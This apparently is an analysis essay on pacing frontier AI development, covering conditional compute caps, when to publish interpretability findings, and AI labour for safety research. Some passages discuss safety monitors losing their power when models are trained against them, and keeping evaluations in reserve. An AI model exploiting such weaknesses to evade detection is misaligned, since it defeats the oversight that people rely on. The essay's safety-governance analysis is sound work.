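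By September 2026, Amodei had another reason to want more time. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently as agents. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He means insight into how to build AI well as much as into what goes wrong with it, so some of the extra study would also help capabilities.

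Slower releases also keep each study useful for longer. Researchers generally have to train new sparse autoencoders for each new model. Suppose a team needs four months after a model's release to map its features and find the ones worth monitoring. If the lab replaces the model every six months, the map is useful for two months. If the lab replaces it once a year, the map is useful for eight months, four times as long.

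However, people are also exposed to a risky model for longer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes this effect in an economic model of a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving chips from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance to 51% in the baseline. The best rule tested that also slowed capability research came within one percentage point of that, so most of the benefit in this model comes from extra safety research and very little from delay. The figures depend on assumptions about how safety knowledge reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Gan also finds that a lab loses little by committing chips to safety before it knows how well the research will work, unless that research also advances capability, as interpretability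 might.

### Understanding as the condition for lifting a cap

Under some caps, understanding models better would increase capability because the rules would then let labs scale further. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, asks whether the limit in each proposal for slowing AI is conditional on something. Pachocki's limits are conditional, because labs could exceed them only after reaching a milestone in understanding their models.

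A finding's indirect effect could then be much larger than its direct effect. If the milestone would otherwise take 40 months of work, a finding that speeds up safety research by 3% brings it forward by 1.2 months. If the limit has held for two years while labs' hardware grew fourfold a year, the next training run could be 16 times the size of the last. On a logarithmic scale, that increase is 29 times as large as a 1.1× efficiency gain.

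Whether this is a harm depends on the cap's purpose. If the cap is meant to let understanding catch up, reaching the milestone sooner is a success, because labs understand their models just as well when they resume scaling and have waited less. But some people also want the delay for other reasons. Amodei hopes that slower progress would give the public time to deliberate about how society uses AI, and better interpretability tools do not speed up that deliberation.

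The milestone also has to measure the right thing. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes between the ability to develop AI safely, the ability to evaluate how risky it is, and the ability to restrain development when necessary. A new monitor mainly improves risk evaluation. If a better monitor is enough for labs to be allowed to scale up, they could end up with a stronger model whose faults they can see but can't fix. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or will find out soon. If he is right, either the limit stays for a long time or labs settle for weaker evidence.

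Labs that want to scale would have a strong incentive to settle for less. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself, noting that Amodei was calling for a slower pace while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The same objection applies to a milestone that labs judge for themselves.

This is an argument for publishing the evidence that a lab has met the condition, so that outsiders can check it. But publishing every detail of a monitor lets developers train against it, on purpose or not, until it stops detecting problems. Hobbhahn and Chan compare this to leaking the test set and want to keep some evaluations in reserve. Outside evaluators working inside the labs could hold those tests. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a partial precedent, because METR published its conclusions and a table of the important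 evidence it could and could not discuss.

### Cheap AI research labour

Interpretability has been short of people as well as time. By 2025 Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If a person needed ten minutes to work out what each feature meant, labelling 30 million would take about 2,500 years of full-time work. Anthropic used an AI system to label them instead.

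AI labour runs on chips, so how much of it a lab can use to understand its models depends on the kind of slowdown. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a lead in compute increasingly turns into a lead in manpower, and puts the US advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. If a shortage of chips caused the slowdown, a lab would have fewer AI researchers than it had planned for, though it might still prefer to have them read activations from an existing model, because new training experiments use more chips. If a cap limited only the size of training runs, the lab could have as many agents studying its models as its spare chips could run.

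Agents could also let more labs profit from published work, because an agent might need only a few days to test a hint that once took an expert team to exploit. But a rival's agents could find a withheld result independently. That search would need chips, so secrecy should last longer in a chip shortage than under a cap on training runs, when labs would have enough chips to search.

### Which findings carry the most risk

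The formula from the publishing calculation also shows how fast the bar rises as the gain grows. The table again assumes that reaching the dangerous level takes 144 times today's effective compute.

| Efficiency gain from the finding | Months lost, continued scaling | Months lost, supply-limited slowdown | Speed-up of safety research needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2% |
| 1.3× | 1.3 | 2.5 | 6% |
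| 2× | 3.3 | 6.7 | 16% |
| 10× | 11 | 22 | 86% |

Hobbhahn and Chan consider foundational insights the riskiest, because they can change how everyone designs or trains networks. Their example is superposition, in which a network represents more features in its activations than it can keep separate. A breakthrough there could make models far easier to interpret, but could also lead to designs that need a tenth of the compute. No result on record comes near that. But Lucius Bushnaq, another of the researchers they consulted, thinks that proper alignment requires understanding a language model well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and expects such knowledge to bring massive capability gains. He wants safety groups to set up vetting and confidentiality agreements before they need them. Stephen Casper advises researchers to avoid most work that would be too risky to publish.

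In a data-limited slowdown, a lab could directly use explanations of what a model has and hasn't learned from its training data to decide what new text to order. In a chip shortage, a reliable way to predict from small tests which changes will fail at full scale would be similarly useful. Both are good candidates for release to a trusted group first, although safety researchers outside that group would find them useful too.

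To Hobbhahn and Chan, detection methods seem less risky because they rarely suggest a new design. One such method is probing, which trains a simple classifier to read a property from a model's activations. Persona vectors weaken that reasoning a little, since a lab can also use them to choose training data. The bigger concern is that labs might train models against detectors, which would matter most under a cap that could be lifted based on a detector's results.

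Finding another circuit (a group of components that performs a task together) usually adds evidence for something researchers already know. Hobbhahn and Chan rate the risk of publishing such work as very low, and a slowdown would not give labs any new use for it.
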